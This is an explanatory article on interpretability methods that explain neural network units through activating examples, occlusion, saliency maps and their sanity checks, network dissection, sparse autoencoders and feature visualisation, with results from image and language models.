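# Explaining neural networks by showing what their parts respond to, in image models and language models

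## What it means to explain a network by showing what its parts respond to

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the network does it. One way to get an explanation is to choose one internal part of the network, find the inputs that make it respond strongly, and show them to a person. Researchers have tried this on networks that process images and on language models, the networks behind chatbots.

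Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They analysed a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and found that one of its internal parts, number 150, responds much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other objects. The network was trained without labels for aeroplanes. Its labels named whole scenes, including airfields, hangars and runways, and pictures of those scenes do not always contain an aeroplane.

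It is hard to tell from pictures alone whether a part of a network responds to aeroplanes. A photograph of an airfield also contains tarmac, sky and low buildings, and a part that responded to any of these would respond to many of the same pictures. Even if the part does respond to aeroplanes, the network might not use that response when it labels a scene. Showing how a part affects the output therefore takes separate evidence from showing what activates it.

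### Layers, units, activations and gradients

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them in weighted sums, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of results.

A *unit* is any part of a network whose response someone studies, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. A unit can be a neuron or a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the neurons in the layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. In image networks, a unit is often a convolutional channel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a map with one activation per position. The *receptive field* is the part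 of the image that can influence the activation at one position. It is small in early layers and grows with depth.

Many methods for studying units rely on gradients. The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input has one entry for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the activation changes as that number rises slightly. Computing all the entries takes little computation, since it requires only one backward pass through the network. The gradient shows which parts of an input matter to the unit and in which direction to change them to raise its activation, but it is accurate only for small changes.

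### How images and text enter a network

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Changing any of these numbers slightly still produces an image. To increase an activation, a researcher can move the image a small step along the gradient, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat.

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to a *one-hot vector*, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the second would be (0, 1, 0, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a table with one row per token, which picks out the token's row. This row is the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers on which the rest of the model operates. Methods that adjust pixels in small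 steps along a gradient do not carry over directly to text, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

The model keeps one list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to these lists. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some layers, known as MLP layers, process each position separately, and people usually mean the hidden units in these layers when they refer to a language model's neurons. Attention layers move information between positions. They compute a query and a key for each position, and when the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the model copies more information from the earlier position to the later one. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the query as what a position is searching for and the key as how attractive it is as a target. A unit's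 activation on one word can therefore depend on much earlier words. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

### Three things to show for a unit

The most direct display marks the part of an existing input that activates the unit. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the level that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions across many images, then highlighted the regions of a given image where its activation was above that level. For one unit, the highlighted regions covered the heads of all the people in the picture. The equivalent for text is a sentence with each word coloured by the unit's activation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) shows such a heat map for a neuron that tracks position in the sentence, which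 no single word would have revealed.

A display can also consist of whole inputs. *Maximally activating examples* are the items in an existing dataset that activate the unit most. Bau and colleagues, for example, printed the top five images for each unit. With language models, researchers collect passages of text in the same way and often have another language model briefly describe what the passages have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that different datasets can yield inconsistent descriptions of the same unit, or no activating examples at all.

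The remaining option is to make a new input. *Activation maximisation* is the search for an input that makes the unit's activation as large as possible, whether or not that input appears in any dataset. When the purpose is to produce something a person can interpret, researchers call it *feature visualisation*. A generated input can separate what the unit responds to, such as an aeroplane, from what usually accompanies it, such as a runway. It can also be unlike any input the network would otherwise receive. In text, the result is gibberish, so researchers who generate text also track its *fluency*, or how probable it is according to a language model. They measure fluency by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token. Lower values mean more fluent text.

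### Two tests of an explanation

All three displays give a person an idea such as "this unit responds to aeroplanes". The person can test that idea by using it to predict the unit's activation on a new input, or to predict how the model's output changes when the unit changes. The usual ways to change a unit are *ablation*, which sets its activation to zero or some neutral value, and *steering*, which raises it. When Bau and colleagues ablated four units that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

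Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned both tests into procedures for language models. Suppose someone explains a neuron as responding to "years between 2000 and 2003". To check the predictions about activation, they collect strings that fit the explanation, such as "2001", and strings that activate the neuron. Precision is the share of fitting strings that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating strings that fit the explanation, so it falls if the neuron also activates on "pizza". To check the effect on the output, they take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the prompt contains a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change to match the new one.

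Huang and colleagues then applied the tests to explanations that OpenAI researchers had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For 300 of the explanations that scored best on OpenAI's own measure, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. They also found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the ways the explanations implied.

An explanation can also do well on one test and badly on the other. A network may hold information that it does not fully use. Belinkov and Glass describe a translation system whose translations had the right tense only 79% of the time, although a simple classifier could recover the right tense from its internal activations about 90% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that activates on text about business and finance but, when amplified, makes the model produce words related to war. Only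 the two facts together suggest that the unit is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a unit that makes the model output words about reputation but responds to inputs that have no simple description.

Across thousands of units in four language models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on activating inputs were generally better at identifying what triggers a unit, while those based on the unit's effects were generally better at identifying what it does to the output. Combining the two usually worked best.

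### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to more than one kind of thing, and researchers call these units *polysemantic*. AISafety.info shows images generated for a well-known neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In language models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A page of top examples may show only one of a polysemantic unit's triggers, and an explanation based on that page will leave out the others.

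The leading explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent red, green and blue. It can assign red to the point (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), three directions spread evenly around a circle. The first neuron's activation then goes up with red and down with green and blue, so it responds to all three colours.

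Some colours can't be told apart from the two neurons alone. A dark red with one third of the full amount of red lands on the point (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of red, green and blue are ever present together. This is why superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

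If a layer does store features this way, it may be possible to recover their directions from the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to two small language models, the encoder takes a layer's activations x at one position and computes

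c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here M is a table of weights with more rows than x has entries, and b is a list of offsets. Each row of M is a direction, and the matching entry of c measures how strongly x points along it, with weak matches cut to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its entry in c. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt x. It also penalises the total size of the entries in c, which pushes most of them to zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. The directions form a large dictionary. Each one is called an *SAE latent*, and researchers study it as a unit like any other.

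Some latents are easy to explain. One that Cunningham and colleagues found activates mostly on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". But SAEs are not trained to produce latents that people can understand, and the latents are labeled only after training. Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the latents they checked in the language model Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent group of output tokens, using thresholds they set. The others may still affect the model's output, for instance by steering attention, but a list of words can't describe what they do.

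In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether SAEs are needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. On this view, neurons mostly grow by association. For example, a neuron that detects "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but grants that the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one calls a single thing. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that written descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a passage. That is far better than the 2023 results, but the comparison passages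 were random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. Like Cammarata, they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron activates both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

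## Finding the image regions that activate a unit

The simplest way to find out which part of a photograph activates a unit is to cover some of the photograph and see whether the activation drops.

### Covering parts of the image

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used this method on two convolutional networks with the same design. One sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and the other into 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took these steps:

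1. They ran 200,000 images through the network and kept the ones that activated the unit most.
2. They made about 5,000 copies of each of these images and covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. The spots lay three pixels apart, so neighbouring patches overlapped.
3. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the unit's activation moved from its value on the original. This gave a map of each image, with high values where the covered pixels had mattered.
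4. They shifted each map so that the position where the unit had been most active lay at the centre, and then averaged the maps.

The shift is necessary because a lamp may be on the left of one photograph and the right of another. The averaged map shows the receptive field that the unit uses in practice. This field was much smaller than the theoretical one, which depends only on the network's design. The table gives the width of both in pixels, as if each were a square.

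| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At pool5, the last stage that preserves spatial position, the measured square has about a seventh of the area of the theoretical receptive field. Showing people the whole theoretical field would therefore show them mostly pixels that hardly affect the unit.

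Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, cut down to the active regions. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, a part of an object, an object or a scene. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Themes in the early layers were mostly colours and simple shapes, while objects and scenes became more common in later layers. In the scene network, 141 of the 256 units at pool5 responded to objects, although that network was given no object labels. Fifteen of these units responded to buildings, and six each responded to a different kind of lamp.

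Covering or removing parts of an image can also show what the network's output depends on. Zhou and colleagues removed labelled objects from a photograph one by one, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, and the wall in only 28%. Objects with their own units also tended to be the ones that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was.

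The region that activates a unit can differ from the region that decides the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the activation of the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. For a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third photograph, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. A classifier combines many channels, so even the most active one may contribute little to the output.

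### Heatmaps from a backward pass

Occlusion is slow, since it takes thousands of runs for a single image. Working backwards from the activation to the pixels takes only one pass. Zeiler and Fergus introduced an early method for this, called deconvolution. They start from one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and go down through the network layer by layer. Their network's pooling layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. On the way up they record where each of these activations was, and on the way down they put the values back in those places. They then replace negative values with zero and apply the layer's filters in reverse. The resulting picture shows the patterns in that image which contributed to the activation.

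Deconvolution can reveal a theme that is hard to see in the image regions themselves. The nine patches that most activated one unit seemed to have little in common, but deconvolution showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. However, the method uses positions recorded from one particular image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the result therefore depends on that image and does not directly show what the unit has learned. The method also failed to produce sharp pictures for the higher layers of a network without pooling layers.

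A simpler method, used by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and display its size at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. The same calculation works for the activation of any unit. Plain gradients look noisy, so researchers often use guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass and produces much cleaner pictures.

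Class activation maps explain a class score by combining whole channels. They apply to networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then take a weighted sum of these averages as the score. If A_k(x, y) is the activation of channel k at a position, and w_k is the weight of that channel for the class, the map is

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k A_k(x, y)

A class activation map has high values where the channels that favour the class are active. A later version, Grad-CAM, replaces the classifier's weights with averaged gradients, so it also works for networks that don't average each channel before the classifier. Both kinds of map are coarse because the last convolutional layer has few positions.

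### Sanity checks and the replies to them

A method could produce a clean, convincing heatmap over the right object without using anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Replacing all the weights removed everything the network had learned, so a heatmap that explained its behaviour should have changed completely. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture at every stage.

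In a second test, the researchers trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for such a network. Its pictures also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training.

Some methods, such as integrated gradients, fell in between. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and it still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The signs of the values had changed almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the class often counted against it, but a person looking only at brightness would not have seen this change.

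Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. If a picture contains a single centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, in which case a good method should produce similar maps for both. In one of the tasks they built to avoid this problem, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed the check on this task.

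The test has another problem, which *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates mathematically. The test rewards maps that change after randomisation, so a method that outputs pure noise, which is different every time, would get an excellent score. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, the opposite of the ranking from the sanity checks.

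These replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but they also make passing the sanity checks a weaker reason to trust a method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two existing methods so that the outline of the bird largely disappeared as the weights became random. The new maps therefore depend on the weights, but covering the pixels they mark is a better test of whether those pixels matter. Adebayo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some backward-pass methods did poorly at distinguishing one neuron from another, which is a concern for anyone studying single units.

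### Network dissection

A heatmap covers one image, and a person has to decide what it shows. Network dissection replaces that judgement with a score computed over a whole dataset of images in which a person or program has outlined every object, part, material and colour. For each unit, the score measures how well the places where the unit is strongly active match each set of outlines.

As before, "strongly active" means in the top 1% of the unit's activations. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

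IoU = (pixels that are both active and in the concept) / (pixels that are active, in the concept, or both)

Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, a concept covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union has 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400, or 25%. With many images, the method adds up both counts over all of them before dividing. It then labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 4%.

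*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used images with outlines, mostly drawn by people, for 1,197 concepts, and a stricter activation threshold of 0.5%. For the later study of the scene network with the aeroplane unit, Bau and colleagues used a separate segmentation model to draw the outlines, which gave them 1,825 concepts. They examined all 512 units in the last convolutional layer and found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, often with several units for one concept. Two layers earlier, they found matches for only 28 kinds of object, but for slightly more parts.

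The aeroplane unit had an overlap of 9.0% with aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested it as a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs not used to train the network. They classified a photograph as an aeroplane whenever the unit's peak activation was above a fixed level. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on everything else. Guessing would give 50%.

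People do not always agree with the automatic labels. In the 2017 study, raters saw a unit's top regions with a short description, without knowing whether a person or the program had written it. For units in the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some mismatched labels were close, such as "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

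The same study tested whether single units match concepts more often than other directions in the layer do. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. When they retrained the upper layers on the rotated units, the network was 51.7% accurate, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers on the original units. Single units therefore matched more concepts than random directions did, but the network could do its task about as well without this match.

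### Removing units to see what the network loses

Bau and colleagues tested whether the scene network uses its individual units, which heatmaps and overlap scores don't show. They ablated the units one at a time, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could then distinguish one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much ablating each one reduced this performance. They used training images for the ranking and separate images for the results below.

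For ski resorts, the four most important units were the snow, mountain, house and tree detectors mentioned earlier.

| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

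Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network could barely recognise them, but its accuracy across all classes was almost unchanged. With only those 20 units, it recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before but could do little else. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

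This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed only the units, so the loss of accuracy must come from them. The other figures in the table rule out the possibility that removing any 20 units would have damaged the network.

Deliberate attacks on the network gave a similar result. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort in ways a person could not see, but that made the network classify it as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activation changed most were those most important to the original class and to the false one.

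This test doesn't fully show that the snow unit matters because it detects snow, since Bau and colleagues picked the units by the damage their removal did and read the labels afterwards. A stricter test would pick units by their labels and then predict the damage. They did something close to this with a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units in one layer whose active regions overlapped most with trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When they forced 20 "door" units to be active, doors appeared on buildings, but almost never in the sky or in a tree. So even when a unit's label is right, its effect on the output depends on the surrounding parts of the image.

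### Objections to the labels

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the 4% cut-off is very low and unexplained, and that even the best published examples reach an overlap of only about 30%. Scores are low partly because a unit counts as active at only 1% of positions. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a unit cannot score above 10% on it, even if the unit is never active anywhere else. A unit unrelated to the concept would score at most about 1%. Even the segmentation model in the 2020 study, built to outline objects, averaged only 23.4% overlap with them. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not which networks had more of them.

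Even so, 4% is a loose match. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels, a unit passes when only about 8% of its active region lies on the concept. Such a label shows that the unit and the concept are related, but a reader who takes it as a description of the unit will often be wrong about when the unit activates.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked at how units respond to images beyond those that activate them most. One unit in AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network, is a less selective detector of monarch butterflies than its top images suggest. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show a monarch, but those are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. With a lower activation threshold, chosen to give the best balance of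 hits and false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something other than a monarch.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one in 580 of the photographs showed a monarch. A unit that wrongly responded to just 10% of the others would still give 58 false alarms for every monarch. Aeroplanes are also rare, making up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the aeroplane unit is equally accurate on aeroplanes and on everything else, a balanced accuracy of 85.6% means more than 80 false alarms for each aeroplane it finds. A unit can therefore be far better than chance and still be unreliable when the thing it responds to is rare.

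Gale and colleagues also checked units that network dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 photographs of which 300 showed buses. For the best such unit in a scene network with the same design as Bau and colleagues', 53 of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed buses, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. In another network, the "bus" unit with the highest overlap had no buses among its top 100. Gale and colleagues grant that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. But their results show that the best-matching label can poorly describe even the images that activate a unit most, and that a page of top images can make a unit look far more selective than it is.

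Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if it activates on the concept and removing it removes the concept's contribution to the prediction. An earlier ablation study found that removing units lowered accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. The drops in the 2020 results are much larger, but they come from removing 20 units at once, selected for their effect. These results are consistent with small groups of units working together to recognize a class, and give less support to the idea of one unit for each concept.

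All methods that highlight regions also have trouble with units that become active because something is missing from the image, since there is no region to highlight. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a unit as one whose activation falls when a certain concept appears in the input. The unit needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and another source of activation to keep it on when the concept is absent. For instance, a network that identifies Irish setters can use the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence. Heatmaps for "Irish setter" will not show this if researchers compute them only on pictures of setters. Hesse and colleagues suggest also computing them on pictures of other dogs, where the snout is present and shows up as evidence against the class.

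### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. A unit therefore has one activation for each patch. To use network dissection on such a network, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places each activation at its patch's position in the image, which gives the same kind of map as a convolutional channel. This map is harder to interpret because attention can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image, so a unit's activation on one patch may be due to something far away. The theoretical receptive field limits this distance in a convolutional network, but a vision transformer usually has no such limit. Only covering other parts of the image, like deleting words from a text,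 can show where the activation came from.

Researchers also label these units without outlines. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to find the word whose scores over many images best follow the unit's activation. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses this method to label the neurons of vision transformers layer by layer, and keeps only labels with a high enough similarity score. The right cut-off depends on the list of words and on the images, so choosing it is at least as delicate as choosing the 4% in network dissection. The labels can also be unstable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, one neuron was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on how many images the method used, from 100 to 50,000. Another neuron's label changed between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".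 Some of these changes are between related words, but "sculpture" would mislead a reader.

Other work looks for better units than neurons. In the rotation experiment, random directions matched fewer concepts than neurons did, but directions trained for the purpose can match many. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) trained 512 directions in a small convolutional network. By the old 4% standard, 407 of them matched a concept. Together they covered 269 different concepts, including 165 kinds of scene and 66 objects.

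Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on image models much as they do on language models, with patches in place of tokens. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares the top images for CLIP's original units with those for SAE latents. The original units look polysemantic, while the latents include ones for blond hair, for land or water in the background, and for images that contain writing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by how similar its activating images are according to a separate image model, and finds more high-scoring units in larger dictionaries. The score is a check on polysemanticity, but a latent could score well without affecting the output. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) applies an SAE to photographs of specimens to help biologists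 record the traits of organisms.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) described network dissection as unexplored for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *D-Scope* (2026) takes a related approach to diffusion models built on transformers. It runs an SAE on a fixed set of images generated by the model and collects the patches where each latent is most active. It skips latents that are active in too few images, so that a single unusual picture cannot fill the display. To change some aspect of a picture, a user can find a latent by its patches, and the system then steers the model along that latent's direction while it generates a new image.

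## Generating images that activate a unit, and what people learn from them

Covering parts of a photograph shows only what activates a unit in that photograph. Activation maximisation instead generates a new image containing whatever raises the unit's activation.

### The search for an image

Let f(x) be the activation of a unit on an image x. The goal is to find the image

x* = argmax f(x)

where argmax means the input at which the function is largest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit this formulation to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who wrote *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. As Simonyan and colleagues describe it, Erhan and colleagues looked for such images by gradient ascent and used them to study the hidden layers of an early type of network that learns without labels.

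Gradient ascent starts from an image of random noise, x₀, and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ε ∇f(xᵢ)

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. Each step changes the image but not the network's weights. A search typically takes a few hundred steps.

The same method works for any kind of unit, including directions and SAE latents. For a convolutional channel, f is usually the average activation over all positions. Researchers have also adapted the search to text, which can't be changed in small steps.

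Gradient ascent makes small changes to a starting image, so it may stop at an image that activates the unit more strongly than similar images do, but less strongly than some other image would. One image also shows only one way to activate the unit. Researchers therefore often generate several images at once and add a term to the objective that makes them differ.

### Why the plain result looks like noise

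Running this search on a modern network without any additions usually produces an image that looks like coloured static, even though it activates the unit strongly. This is mainly because images have so many pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so if changing each one by an invisible amount adds 0.0001 to the activation, changing them all adds about 15. The quickest way to raise the activation is therefore to alter every pixel slightly, in a fine pattern that means nothing to a person.

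The objective does not favour images that look like photographs. The network was trained only on photographs, so its activations on other images could be almost anything. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, link the static in the generated images to the invisible changes that can make a network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom. Images generated from networks trained to withstand such changes contain less static.

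### Four ways to make the images legible

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. R can be the overall size of the pixel values, or the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so is high for static and low for smooth areas. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such methods and produced clearer images than earlier work. However, an edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels, so smoothing can remove edges that the unit responds to.

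Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search favors images with a high average activation across these small changes. Moving a pattern of static by one pixel can stop it from activating the unit, but an eye is still recognizable after the same shift.

Researchers can also change what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, with slow waves making up the broad shapes and fast waves the fine grain. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) let the search adjust the strength and position of these waves instead of the pixels, and scaled up the slow ones so that each step affects them more. This makes the search more likely to arrive at an image with broad shapes, without ruling out any image. Together with random shifts and rotations, this method produced the pictures of GoogLeNet,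 an image network also known as Inception-V1, that made feature visualisation popular. Most of the experiments described below used it.

The most realistic pictures come from a learned image prior. A researcher first trains a second network, called a generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search then looks for the list whose image activates the unit most:

z* = argmax f(G(z))

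where G is the generator. The trouble is that nobody can tell which network a detail comes from. If the picture for a dog unit includes a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or the generator may have learned that dogs wear them. Fel and colleagues avoided learned priors for this reason.

### MACO

The 2017 method works poorly on larger and more recent networks. Fel and colleagues used it to generate images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found that the images had far more of their energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks.

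Their own method, MACO, makes this impossible. Every wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its peaks lie. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image, r holds the fixed magnitudes, and φ holds the phases. The fast waves can never become stronger than they are in an average photograph, so static cannot build up. Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method also halves the number of values to search and needs only two kinds of random change, added noise and cropping. It records where the gradients were large during the search and makes the rest of the picture transparent.

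Fel and colleagues checked the results by giving the generated images to six other networks. For images generated from the vision transformer, one of these networks, EfficientNet, assigned 63% of the MACO images and 25% of those made with the 2017 method to the intended class.

However, the images that people find easy to read are far from those that activate a unit most. When Fel and colleagues removed the random noise and cropping from MACO, the class score that its images reached rose from about 5 to almost 12, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. The researchers also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a pattern whose frequencies are unlike those of a photograph, a method that restricts images to natural frequencies may not be able to show it.

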